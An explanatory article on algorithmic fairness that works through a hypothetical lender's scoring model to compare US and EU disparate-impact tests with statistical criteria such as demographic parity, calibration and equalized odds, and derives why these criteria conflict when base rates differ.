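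All of these tests assume a yes-or-no decision. Many employers rank candidates and interview from the top, or let a recruiter weigh the score along with other factors. A vendor could set a cutoff that passes equal shares of men and women, even though most of the women who pass score just above it and most of the men who pass score near the top. If recruiters then go by rank, they will interview a larger share of the men, and the equal pass rates won't show it.

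The parties may also dispute whom to count. The lender's figures cover only people who applied, so they would miss anyone its advertising had discouraged from applying. *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* (Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) suggests that for loans the better population is everyone who would have been eligible, but the size of that group is often unknown. Courts have accepted applicants as a substitute when they are representative enough.

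### Validity and differential prediction

How strong a justification has to be is a legal question, but the main statistical question is validity, which is whether the score predicts something legitimate, such as job performance or repayment. One way to validate a hiring test under the Uniform Guidelines is to show that people with higher scores do better at the job. The lender could offer similar evidence, because the correlation between having a high score and repaying is 0.59 in each group, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction.

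A valid score need not be calibrated. If people with a score of 0.8 repaid 60% of the time and people with a score of 0.2 repaid 10% of the time, the scores would be wrong as probabilities but would still separate good risks from bad. Overall validity also doesn't show that a score means the same thing in every group. Psychologists check that by looking for differential prediction. They fit a separate line to each group's data:

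performance = a + b × score

If a or b differs between groups, the same score predicts different performance. Suppose the line is 20 + 0.5 × score for men and 26 + 0.5 × score for women. For a man and a woman who both score 60, the lines predict performance of 50 and 56. An employer who uses the men's line for everyone will underrate women by 6 points on average.

In *Test Bias* (1968), Anne Cleary defined a test as biased if its predictions for a group are consistently too high or too low. She compared admission test scores with the grades of Black and white students at three racially integrated colleges. At two of them, she found no significant difference between the two groups' regression lines. At the third, the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so by her definition it was biased in their favour.

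Robert Thorndike objected in *Concepts of Culture-Fairness* (1971) that a test can satisfy Cleary's criterion and still shut out many capable people from the lower-scoring group. He proposed that the share of each group selected should be proportional to the share that could succeed. In *Bias in Selection* (1973), Nancy Cole required that people who would succeed have the same chance of selection in every group. Cole's rule is the same as equal opportunity, which Hardt and his coauthors proposed for machine learning in 2016.

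The three definitions disagree about the lender:

| Definition | What it compares | Group A | Group B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary | Repayment among high and low scorers | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Fair |
| Thorndike | Approvals per applicant who would repay | 600/560 = 1.07 | 400/440 = 0.91 | Unfair to B |
| Cole | Share approved among those who would repay | 85.7% | 72.7% | Unfair to B |

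In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick found that Thorndike's and Cole's rules each give a different answer when applied to the people rejected instead of the people accepted. Suppose the lender has money for only 500 loans and follows Thorndike by making 280 in A and 220 in B, which is one loan for every two applicants who would repay. It then refuses 720 people in A, where 440 would default, and 780 in B, where 560 would. That is 1.64 refusals per likely defaulter in A and 1.39 in B, so the rule looks fair to both groups when we count loans but unfair to A when we count refusals. Cleary's definition avoids this problem, and professional standards for employment testing largely followed it.

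The 1978 Uniform Guidelines say a test may be unfair when one group typically scores lower and the difference does not show up in job performance. An employer whose test has an adverse impact should generally investigate this where technically feasible. If the lower-scoring group performs better than its scores indicate, the employer can replace the test or change how it uses the scores, so that the chance of selection is compatible with the chance of success. Unfairness in Cleary's sense triggers this remedy, but the remedy itself sounds a little like Thorndike's criterion. The Guidelines call fairness "a developing concept".

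This standard is close to calibration within groups, but it doesn't require scores to be accurate as probabilities. Tests have seldom failed it in practice. Most studies of cognitive tests in hiring found that a single regression line for all groups slightly overpredicted the performance of Black employees, even where the tests excluded many Black applicants. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010) later used large simulations to argue that the standard statistical methods could show overprediction where none existed and miss real differences in slope between groups.

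Biased performance data can also cause differential prediction, which Raghavan and Kim treat as a warning that similar people may have received different ratings. If supervisors mark women down, a good test will appear to overpredict women's performance, and lowering women's predicted scores to match the ratings would make the test worse. An auditor has to find out how the employer measured performance before deciding what to fix.

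The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive portions of the Guidelines. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC says the rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret the Guidelines.

### Does any law require equalized odds?

None of the laws covered so far requires equal true-positive rates or equal false-positive rates. Unequal error rates could still serve as evidence, because an employer would struggle to defend a test as job-related if it predicted men's performance well but women's hardly at all.

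Some economists want error rates to play a larger part. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) measured disparate impact in judges' pretrial release decisions by comparing release rates among defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. Grossman and colleagues reply that such measures confuse the decision rule with the people it applies to. They give an example with two groups of 100 defendants. Low-risk defendants have a 10% chance of violating the terms of release, and high-risk defendants have a 40% chance. The judge identifies each defendant's risk level perfectly, releases everyone at low risk and detains everyone at high risk.

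| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, released | 70 | 60 |
| High risk, detained | 30 | 40 |
| Would comply if released | 63 + 18 = 81 | 54 + 24 = 78 |
| Released among those who would comply | 63 of 81 = 78% | 54 of 78 = 69% |
| Would violate if released | 7 + 12 = 19 | 6 + 16 = 22 |
| Released among those who would violate | 7 of 19 = 37% | 6 of 22 = 27% |

In the middle and bottom rows, the first number in each sum is for low-risk defendants and the second is for high-risk ones. Group 2 does worse on both release rates, although the judge treats people of equal risk identically. Arnold and his coauthors' measure averages the two gaps, weighted by how many defendants would comply and how many would violate. The result is about 0.09 against Group 2. The judge could reduce this gap only by detaining some low-risk defendants or releasing some high-risk ones.

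Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. A threshold rule fixes the risk of the marginal person, the one right at the cutoff, but error rates average over everyone on either side. They change with the mix of people even if the rule stays the same. The lender's error rates for B would equal those for A if B had 600 high scorers instead of 400, with no change to the model or the threshold.

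Deborah Hellman takes the more moderate position that unequal error rates are a reason to investigate further, particularly when they disadvantage a group that has suffered discrimination before. Grossman and colleagues answer that selection rates already serve as a signal to investigate, that people understand them more easily, and that courts have used them for decades. But selection rates also vary with the mix of risks, so inframarginality is no reason to prefer them to error rates. The better arguments for them are that they are simple and don't depend on unobserved outcomes.

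### Risk-adjusted disparity and the police stops study

An alternative that avoids the problem is to compare people of similar risk. Risk-adjusted regression first estimates each person's risk from all the available information. It then fits a model of the actual decisions:

log-odds of the decision = α_group + γ × risk

The term α_group captures any difference in treatment between groups at the same level of risk. If risk fully explains the decisions, α is the same for every group. The term corresponds to the first two steps of a claim together, because it measures the part of a disparity that the stated goal does not justify.

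Grossman and colleagues applied the method to police searches in California, where state law requires officers to record details of every stop. They started with the 50 agencies that recorded the most stops in 2022 and removed cases in which officers had little discretion, such as stops of people with outstanding arrest warrants. That left 1,516,316 stops. Officers chose to search 20% of the Black people they stopped, 15% of the Hispanic people and 9% of the white people. They found contraband in 32% of the searches of Black people, 29% of those of Hispanic people and 34% of those of white people. These success rates correspond to predictive parity, and an auditor who checked only them would have seen a difference of just two points between Black and white people.

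For each agency, the researchers trained a model on discretionary searches to predict whether a search would find contraband, then used it to estimate the risk for everyone the agency had stopped. In most of the ten largest agencies, officers were significantly more likely to search Black and Hispanic people than white people with similar estimated risk. Leaving race and gender out of the risk model produced similar results.

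The method's weak point is that only a search reveals whether someone is carrying contraband. It assumes that officers did not act on anything relevant that is missing from the records, but they may well notice things they don't record. For several agencies, the disparity would remain even if the records omitted a factor about as important as the offence that prompted the stop. It is also unclear whether disparate-impact law covers police searches, so the findings are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as proof of a violation.

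The study then looked for less discriminatory alternatives. The researchers built simple rules from the city, the reason for the stop, any contraband in plain view and any evidence of a crime. An officer would add two small whole numbers and compare the total with a threshold. For most of the ten agencies, at least one such rule had a smaller racial disparity than actual practice, would be expected to find at least as much contraband, and required no more searches. That is roughly what a plaintiff must show at the last step of a claim, although Raghavan and Kim note that very few plaintiffs win at that step.

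The last step therefore compares two practices rather than holding one to a fixed target. An alternative to the lender's model would have to serve the lender's needs equally well and have an approval-rate gap smaller than 20 points, but it would not have to eliminate the gap. Tobia thinks any reduction should count.

A smaller gap does not always mean the disadvantaged group is better off. Grossman and colleagues imagine a police force that searches 1% of Black residents and 1% of white residents, using "furtive movements" as a criterion even though they do not help it find weapons. Dropping this criterion would cut the search rates to 0.5% for Black residents and 0.4% for white residents. Both groups would benefit, but disparate-impact law would give the police no reason to make the change, because it creates a gap where there was none.

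Measured with its own score, the lender's risk-adjusted disparity is zero, since it approves every high scorer and refuses every low scorer in both groups. But if the lender ignored information that would have identified more good borrowers in B, a new estimate of risk that included it might show a disparity.

### Conditional demographic disparity in Europe

European courts also start from the proportions of each group that a practice helps or harms, but they rely less on particular tests. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered a British rule requiring two years' service before workers could claim unfair dismissal. When the rule took effect, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, a ratio of 0.89. The Court doubted that the difference was large enough, but said a smaller disparity could count if it persisted over a long period.

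Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that this flexibility is deliberate, and that no metric can replace a judge's view of the context. They propose conditional demographic disparity as standard evidence for the judge to start from. A group suffers demographic disparity if it makes up a larger share of the people refused than of the people accepted. The conditional version makes the same comparison among people who are alike in some respect that can legitimately affect the decision.

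Group B makes up 60% of the people the lender refused and 40% of those it approved, which is a demographic disparity of 20 points. Now suppose that the applicants had asked for loans of different sizes:

| | A approved | A refused | B approved | B refused | B's share of approved | B's share of refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 560 | 240 | 280 | 120 | 33% | 33% |
| Large loans | 40 | 160 | 120 | 480 | 75% | 75% |
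| All loans | 600 | 400 | 400 | 600 | 40% | 60% |

The disparity disappears after controlling for loan size. The lender approves 70% of small loans and 20% of large ones in both groups, but B's applicants ask for large loans more often. Whether this clears the lender depends on whether loan size is a legitimate reason for refusal and why B's applicants need to borrow more.

The main difficulty with the proposal is that the choice of condition can decide the case. If a lender applies one cutoff to everyone and conditions on its own score, it will never show a disparity. In their 2023 paper on EU law and algorithmic fairness, Hilde Weerts and colleagues stress that fairness metrics contain moral assumptions their users often leave unstated. Wachter and her coauthors would probably agree, since they leave the choice of condition to the court.

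Other researchers have tested or questioned the idea. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues (2023) trained models under fairness constraints in three scenarios, got different results in each, and concluded that legal fairness depends on the case and its justification. Reuben Binns, Jeremias Adams-Prassl and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that some biased algorithms amount to direct discrimination, Europe's term for disparate treatment. European law rarely allows a defendant to justify direct discrimination, so if they are right, a statistic designed for indirect discrimination would be the wrong one to start with.

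This measure also understates disparities for small groups. If B had only 10 applicants and the lender approved 4 of them, B would make up 0.7% of approvals and 1.5% of refusals. The disparity would fall from 20 points to less than 1, even though each group's approval rate would be unchanged.

Wachter and her coauthors are more critical of equalized odds. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), they argue that the criterion treats recorded outcomes as a neutral baseline, so a model can satisfy it while reproducing existing inequality. They also argue that EU law aims to reduce such inequality, and that a company that relies on equal error rates should have to justify that choice.

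### How the legal tests and criteria match

In this table, a close match means the legal test and the criterion compare essentially the same quantities. A loose match means the two overlap or one can serve as evidence for the other.

| Legal test | What it compares | Nearest criterion | Match | The lender's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule (US agencies, employment) | Ratio of selection rates, with a cutoff of 0.8 | Demographic parity | Close | 0.67, though the rule does not cover credit |
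| Disparity in US courts | Selection rates, allowing for chance and sometimes for size | Demographic parity | Close | z = 8.9 |
| Job-relatedness or business need (US) | Scores and a legitimate outcome | Calibration within groups; predictive parity | Loose | Correlation of 0.59 in both groups |
| Unfairness under the Uniform Guidelines | Performance of people with similar scores | Calibration within groups | Close | No difference between groups |
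| Less discriminatory alternative (US) | Disparities of two practices that serve the same need | Demographic parity | Loose | Depends on the rival model |
| Particular disadvantage (EU and Great Britain) | Proportions helped or harmed, with no fixed threshold | Demographic parity; conditional demographic disparity | Loose | 20 points, or zero given loan size |
| Legitimate aim and proportionality (EU and Great Britain) | The practice's usefulness and its harm | Calibration within groups | Loose | The score predicts repayment equally well in both groups |
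| No law covered here | True-positive and false-positive rates | Equalized odds | Absent | 85.7% against 72.7%; 27.3% against 14.3% |

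## Which fairness criteria cannot hold together, and why?

The lender's model satisfies predictive parity and calibration within groups but fails demographic parity and equalized odds. While the base rates differ, no model that approves anyone can satisfy all four criteria, whatever its data or threshold. You can check this with school algebra.

### Predictive parity and equalized odds

Take one group with N applicants and base rate p. In that group, pN applicants would repay and (1 − p)N would default. The lender approves TPR × pN people who would repay and FPR × (1 − p)N who would default, where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Now let PPV, short for positive predictive value, be the share of approved applicants who repay. For every approved applicant who repays, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV who default, so

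[FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Solving for FPR gives the identity at the centre of Chouldechova's paper:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

The identity only counts people in different ways, so it holds for every model and every human decision-maker. These are the lender's numbers:

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | TPR | Product = FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.56/0.44 = 1.273 | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 | 0.857 | 0.273 |
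| Group B | 0.44/0.56 = 0.786 | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 | 0.727 | 0.143 |

The ratio of the false-positive rate to the true-positive rate equals (1 − PPV)/PPV times the odds of repayment, p/(1 − p). Predictive parity makes (1 − PPV)/PPV the same in both groups, but the odds of repayment are 1.6 times as high in A as in B. The false-positive rate must therefore be 32% of the true-positive rate in A and 20% in B. Equalized odds requires both rates to match across groups, which would make these percentages equal, so the model cannot satisfy both criteria.

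*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives the two exact exceptions to this conflict, which are decisions with no true positives and decisions with no false positives. A lender that approved half of the future repayers in each group and no defaulters would satisfy both criteria despite wrongly refusing the other half, but few real lenders can avoid every default.

The lender can equalize its error rates if it gives up predictive parity. Suppose it refuses a random 69 of A's 600 high scorers and approves a random 69 of B's 600 low scorers. The true-positive rate is then 76% in both groups and the false-positive rate is 24%. But 80% of the approved borrowers in A repay, compared with 71% in B, and the lender treats people with the same score differently because of their group.

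In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, which gives odds of 1.04 and 0.64. If "positive" means a high-risk rating, then at any cutoff where that rating is equally reliable for both groups, the ratio of false-positive to true-positive rate must be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Critics of ProPublica's analysis had argued that its cutoff of 4 on the ten-point scale was too low and that 7 would be better. Chouldechova found substantial imbalance at both cutoffs.

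That answers the suggestion that ProPublica simply picked a bad cutoff, but it doesn't prove the whole gap was unavoidable, because the identity fixes only the ratio of the two rates within each group, not their size. A tool that separated reoffenders from others more accurately could have had smaller gaps.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar one for scores, using three conditions. One is calibration within groups, and the other two concern average scores:

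- Balance for the positive class: people who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who would default have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that if a score satisfies all three conditions, either the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. Perfect prediction means that, for every combination of the model's input values, either everyone with those values has the outcome or nobody does.

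The lender's score is calibrated, so it has to fail at least one of the balance conditions, and it fails both. Future repayers have an average score of 0.71 in A and 0.64 in B. Future defaulters average 0.36 in A and 0.29 in B.

To prove the theorem for these base rates, start with calibration. If 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 repay, the scores of those people add up to the number who repay, and the same is true at every other score. All the scores in A must therefore add up to 560, and all the scores in B to 440. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of repayers. The balance conditions say that x and y are the same in both groups, so

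Group A: 440x + 560y = 560

Group B: 560x + 440y = 440

Rearranging gives x = 1.273(1 − y) for A and x = 0.786(1 − y) for B. Both equations hold only if 1 − y = 0, so y = 1 and x = 0. Since no score can be above 1 or below 0, every repayer must score exactly 1 and every defaulter exactly 0. The multipliers 1.273 and 0.786 are the same repayment odds as in Chouldechova's identity. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

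When base rates are equal, a model can meet all three conditions but won't necessarily do so. Giving everybody the same score, equal to the common base rate, would meet them but be useless to the lender. More informative scores may also qualify.

The theorem covers every method of assigning scores, including methods that use group membership or chance. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* explains that a model that passes hard cases to a loan officer can meet all the conditions on the cases it keeps, for instance if the base rates happen to match in those cases. But the theorem still applies to the combined decisions of the model and the loan officer.

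However, the theorem does not rule out a calibrated score that leads to decisions with equal error rates. Return to the lender that swapped 69 applicants in each group, and suppose it now gives everyone a new score, equal to the repayment rate of the approved or refused applicants in their own group:

| | New score if approved | New score if refused |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Group B | 0.71 | 0.20 |

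These scores are calibrated within each group, and a single threshold of 0.5 reproduces the lender's decisions, so the error rates are equal. The balance conditions still fail because they apply to average scores, and predictive parity also fails. Raghavan's survey credits the general version of this construction to Reich and Vijaykumar, and notes that it works only if users of the score do nothing but apply the threshold. A loan officer who examined the scores would see that approved applicants in B are riskier than approved applicants in A.

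### Demographic parity

Demographic parity needs separate treatment because its conflicts have different exceptions. Whether it conflicts with the reliability of a decision depends on how much reliability we ask for. Predictive parity looks only at approved applicants. Statisticians use the term sufficiency for a stronger requirement, which also covers the people the lender refused:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ, G = B), for Ŷ = 1 and for Ŷ = 0

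In other words, once we know the decision, knowing the group tells us nothing more about the outcome. Let s be a group's selection rate and q the share of its refused applicants who would have repaid. Everyone who would repay is among either the approved or the refused, so

p = s × PPV + (1 − s) × q

If s, PPV and q are the same in both groups, p must be the same. So when base rates differ, demographic parity and sufficiency cannot both hold, even for a perfect predictor.

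The formula also gives the size of the gap. Under sufficiency, subtracting B's equation from A's leaves

s_A − s_B = (p_A − p_B)/(PPV − q)

For the lender, this is 0.12/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.2, so a 12-point difference in base rates becomes a 20-point difference in approval rates. Because PPV − q cannot be more than 1, the approval gap is at least as large as the base-rate gap, and it grows as the model gets worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones.

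With equalized odds, the approval gap behaves in the opposite way. A group's selection rate is

s = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, then

s_A − s_B = (p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR)

With unequal base rates, this gap is zero only if TPR equals FPR. The lender would then approve future defaulters as often as future repayers, so its decisions would carry no information about who repays. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) derives the same condition. Approving applicants by lottery meets this condition, as does approving everyone. For an informative model, the gap is between zero and the base-rate gap. After the lender swaps its 69 applicants, the gap is 0.12 × 0.517, or about 6 points, with approval rates of 53% in A and 47% in B.

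*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026) recommends checking whether base rates differ before relying on demographic parity. That is good advice for a developer choosing a criterion, but an employer facing a disparate-impact claim can't choose, because the plaintiff will begin with selection rates whatever the base rates are.

Equal selection rates and equal PPV can hold together if no criterion applies to the refused applicants. Suppose the lender approves all 400 high scorers in B and a random 400 of the 600 in A. It approves 40% of each group, and 80% of the approved borrowers in each group repay. But it refuses 200 high scorers in A, so 40% of A's refused applicants would have repaid, compared with 20% of B's.

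This combination forces a lender to turn away more future repayers as the gap in base rates grows. The number of approved repayers in a group is both s × PPV × N and p × TPR × N, so if s and PPV are equal across groups, p × TPR must be too. With base rates of 80% and 10%, a lender could approve at most one in eight of the future repayers in the first group, even if it approved every one in the second. The 2020 review makes the same point and concludes that such a predictor has limited use when base rates are far apart.

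A calibrated score that takes more than two values can also produce equal approval rates at a particular threshold. Suppose half of group A's applicants score 0.9 and half score 0.22, while half of group B's score 0.7 and half score 0.18. The average scores, 0.56 and 0.44, equal the groups' repayment rates, as calibration requires. A threshold of 0.5 approves 50% of each group, but predictive parity fails because 90% of approved borrowers repay in A and 70% in B.

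The table compares the lender's original policy with the alternatives. Each cell gives the figure for A and then for B.

| Policy | Approved | Repay, among approved | Would repay, among refused | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60%, 40% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 86%, 73% | 27%, 14% |
| Swap 69 applicants in each group | 53%, 47% | 80%, 71% | 29%, 20% | 76%, 76% | 24%, 24% |
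| Approve 400 high scorers in each group | 40%, 40% | 80%, 80% | 40%, 20% | 57%, 73% | 18%, 14% |
| Approve half of each group by lottery | 50%, 50% | 56%, 44% | 56%, 44% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Perfect prediction | 56%, 44% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |

The conflict between sufficiency and equalized odds has received the most attention of the three pairwise conflicts, because of COMPAS. It matters less under the laws covered here, since none of them requires equal error rates. The conflict between demographic parity and sufficiency is closer to an actual case, in which the plaintiff points to unequal selection rates, the employer replies that the score is equally reliable for everyone, and both can be right.

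### A perfect predictor and the four-fifths rule

The perfect predictor in the last row still has an impact ratio of 0.44/0.56 = 0.786. An employer with the same figures, whose test passed exactly the applicants who could do the job, would fail the four-fifths rule. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap would also be statistically significant (z = 5.4).

A perfect predictor approves exactly the people who would succeed, so its impact ratio is the ratio of the base rates. It passes the four-fifths rule only if the lower base rate is at least 80% of the higher one. No model that satisfies sufficiency can have a higher impact ratio, because the ratio for such a model is (p_B − q)/(p_A − q), which is largest when q is zero. In the lender example, every such model has an impact ratio below 0.8.

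Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, suggests a useful, if weak, test of a fairness measure, which is whether a perfect predictor would meet it, and points out that equal selection rates fail this test. A defender of demographic parity could answer that a perfect prediction is not necessarily fair if past discrimination shaped the outcome being predicted. In court, an employer with a perfect test would have about as strong a business-necessity defence as possible, and a plaintiff would struggle to find an alternative that served the employer equally well.

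### Other combinations

Miconi also proves that Thorndike's criterion, the number of people selected per person who would succeed, conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ and there are any false positives. Dividing the formula for s by p shows why:

s/p = TPR + FPR × (1 − p)/p

By this criterion, the lender's original model was unfair to B. Equalizing the model's error rates makes it unfair to A instead, because the lender then makes 0.95 approvals per future repayer in A and 1.07 in B.

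Some sets of three criteria are compatible. If the lender refused 91 of A's 600 high scorers at random and kept its decisions for B unchanged, it would satisfy predictive parity, equal opportunity and Thorndike's criterion together. The false-positive rates would still differ. The change would turn away about 73 people in A who would have repaid, and nobody in B would gain a loan. Raghavan's survey describes a more general result by Pleiss and colleagues, who found that meeting even compatible criteria can require worse predictions for one group with no benefit to any other.

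*Maximal Fairness* (2023) examines which of seven criteria, including demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive parity and equal accuracy, can hold together. For yes-or-no predictions about two groups, it finds twelve combinations that can be satisfied but to which no further criterion can be added. Five of them contain three criteria and seven contain only two. A developer who promises to satisfy four of the seven therefore generally cannot do so.

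### The Pokémon Theorem

Matsui Smola and Smola proved that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair, even if the criteria are compatible and the model meets all of them.

In this framework, a criterion compares the average of some quantity across two groups. Demographic parity, for instance, compares the average of a variable that is 1 for approved applicants and 0 for refused ones. The theorem is that if the groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite list and still fail another.

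For example, if half the applicants in A have one credit card and half have three, while everyone in B has two, an auditor who compares the average number of cards will find no difference. But a rule that approves only people with exactly two cards would accept all of B and none of A. The auditor could also compare the share of people with two cards, but if the data can take enough different values, another pair of groups could match on both measures and differ in some other way.

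The proof is geometric. It represents the difference between the two groups' data as an arrow, δ, in a space that can have infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction, v. A criterion holds when its direction is at a right angle to δ, which we write as ⟨v, δ⟩ = 0. With only finitely many directions to check, δ can be at a right angle to all of them without being zero. The direction of δ itself then gives a criterion that fails, because

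⟨δ/‖δ‖, δ⟩ = ‖δ‖ > 0

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the arrow. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The groups' data must differ. If they were identical, every criterion of this kind would hold for any model that does not use group membership.
- The data must be able to take infinitely many values for such groups to exist for every checklist. If there are only d possible values, d − 1 well-chosen checks are enough. The lender's score has two values, so comparing the share of high scorers settles whether the groups' scores have the same distribution.
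- The kernel, a function that measures how similar two people's data are, must be "characteristic". This means that two different distributions never produce the same arrow. Several common kernels have this property.
- There are two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. Definitions of fairness based on cause and effect, or on comparing similar individuals, are outside the framework.

Unlike the conflicts derived above, this result doesn't need unequal base rates. It is also a different kind of result, because the criteria on the checklist may be compatible with each other. The paper connects the two kinds of result by considering infinite checklists. For example, if selection rates are equal at every possible threshold, the groups' scores have the same distribution. It then proves that any two of the three main notions (equal score distributions, equal distributions among people with the same outcome,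 and sufficiency) conflict when base rates differ, unless the scores are perfect or uninformative.

The theorem is a good reply to a vendor who presents a list of passed metrics as proof of fairness. Its practical force is limited because the criterion that fails might be irrelevant. If applicants in A tend to have longer email addresses, a criterion that compares their length will fail, but a court is unlikely to care. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the application.

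Their experiments also suggest that a well-chosen list of criteria can cover much of the difference between two groups' data. They measured how much of that difference, by a standard squared distance, remained after applying the best possible set of criteria of a given size. Reducing it to 10% took twelve criteria for men and women in a well-known income dataset, two for Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, and thirty for white and non-white respondents in Californian census data. These criteria were mathematically optimal, so an auditor using a conventional list might need more.

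### What the theorems leave open

The conflicts derived here concern exact equality, whereas the law usually tolerates some difference. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows that for a score that is calibrated overall, total violations shrink as the score becomes more accurate. It also shows that the conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity, such as the amount a borrower repays, instead of a yes or no. In its counterexample, an imperfect model satisfies both calibration and balance even though the groups' average outcomes differ.

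The theorems take the recorded outcome as true, so biased records produce wrong base rates and error rates. The theorems also treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) instead models people who respond to how an institution will classify them. In this model, the institution first equalizes error rates, partly by randomizing some decisions. It then adjusts the stakes, such as the size of a fine or a benefit, until both groups behave the same way. The base rates are then equal, so predictive parity and equalized odds can both hold.

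This relies on the theorem's exception, so it doesn't refute the theorem. But the same decision may then have different consequences for different groups. For instance, a lender might have to offer borrowers in group B a larger reward for repaying on time than borrowers in group A. Penn and Patty find that equal stakes are also possible in many circumstances, but not in general. Their mechanism also assumes that people can change the outcome in response to incentives, which is more plausible for paying taxes on time than for repaying a loan after losing a job.

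The mathematics also doesn't determine which criterion to give up when they conflict, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one. Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal punishment under a simple sentencing policy in which a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to the sentence. If a rating adds ten months and the false-positive rates differ by 20 percentage points, people who would not reoffend serve an average of two months longer in the group with the higher rate. This is a reason to care about error rates wherever a mistaken rating leads directly to a penalty.

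Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about how far the point extends. According to Raghavan's survey, Brian Hedden argues that only calibration bears on fairness, because even the best possible predictions can have unequal error rates without group membership influencing them. Deborah Hellman argues that calibration concerns what we should believe, while fairness concerns what we do. She would look instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, as a sign of how a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. For the lender, that ratio is 120 to 80 in A and 80 to 120 in B. The difference is another case of inframarginality, since the lender applied the same cutoff to both groups, but it could be misread as a sign that the lender worries more about refusing good borrowers in A.

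## Does the conflict remain when the law allows some slack?

When base rates differ, the theorems rule out exact equality on all the criteria at once, but the four-fifths rule and the courts' significance tests both allow some difference between groups. Whether a model can meet approximate versions of the criteria at the same time depends mostly on how far apart the base rates are.

### Repairing the lender's rule

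The lender can equalize its error rates by reversing its decisions on 69 applicants in each group, as described earlier. It then approves about 88.5% of A's high scorers, all of B's high scorers and about 11.5% of B's low scorers, and the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.883. An employer with these figures would meet both the four-fifths rule and equalized odds.

The swap lowers accuracy from 80% to 75.9%. If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, the lender's profit falls by 14%. The swap also breaks predictive parity, and treating people with the same score differently because of their group may itself be unlawful.

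The lender could also swap fewer applicants, or more:

| Swapped in each group | Impact ratio | z | Gap in true- and false-positive rates | Gap in repayment among those approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 8.9 | 13.0 points | 0 | 80.0% |
| 45 | 0.80 | 4.9 | 4.5 points | 6.1 points | 77.3% |
| 69 | 0.88 | 2.8 | 0 | 8.8 points | 75.9% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0 | 5.8 points, in B's favour | 12.0 points | 74.0% |

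With 45 swaps, the lender just reaches an impact ratio of 0.8, and no other gap is much larger than 6 points. If gaps of that size are acceptable, the model also roughly satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity.

A court might not be satisfied, because z is still 4.9 after 45 swaps and 2.8 after 69. Under the four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms". The lender would need 79 swaps to bring z below 1.96, and the impact ratio would then be 0.92. A larger lender would have less slack, except in courts that also require practical significance.

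How much slack a tolerance allows also depends on whether we count repayments or defaults. After 69 swaps, approved borrowers in B repay 0.89 times as often as those in A, which seems close enough by the four-fifths rule. But they default 1.44 times as often (29% against 20%), which seems too far apart. None of the laws covered here sets a tolerance for predictive parity, so a company that claims to satisfy it approximately has chosen both the measure and the margin itself.

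### How far apart can the base rates be?

Under equalized odds, the gap in approval rates is the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. A mortgage example in Bargh shows how much smaller the approval gap can be than a large base-rate gap. A bank receives 6,000 applications from experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 from young workers, a tenth of whom would. In both groups, the bank's model approves 70% of the people who would repay on time and 30% of those who would not.

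The model therefore passes 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. Bargh considers only exact parity, which the model fails. But the impact ratio is 0.785, just short of the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule, even though one group's base rate is more than three times the other's.

The ratio is this high only because the model makes so many mistakes. If it approved 90% of future repayers and 10% of the others, the approval rates would be 37% and 18%, for a ratio of 0.49. Greater accuracy therefore makes it harder to satisfy both equalized odds and the four-fifths rule. When base rates are centred on 50%, a model with the repaired lender's true-positive rate of 75.9% and false-positive rate of 24.1% can meet both if the base rates differ by no more than about 21 points. For a perfect predictor, the limit is 11 points.

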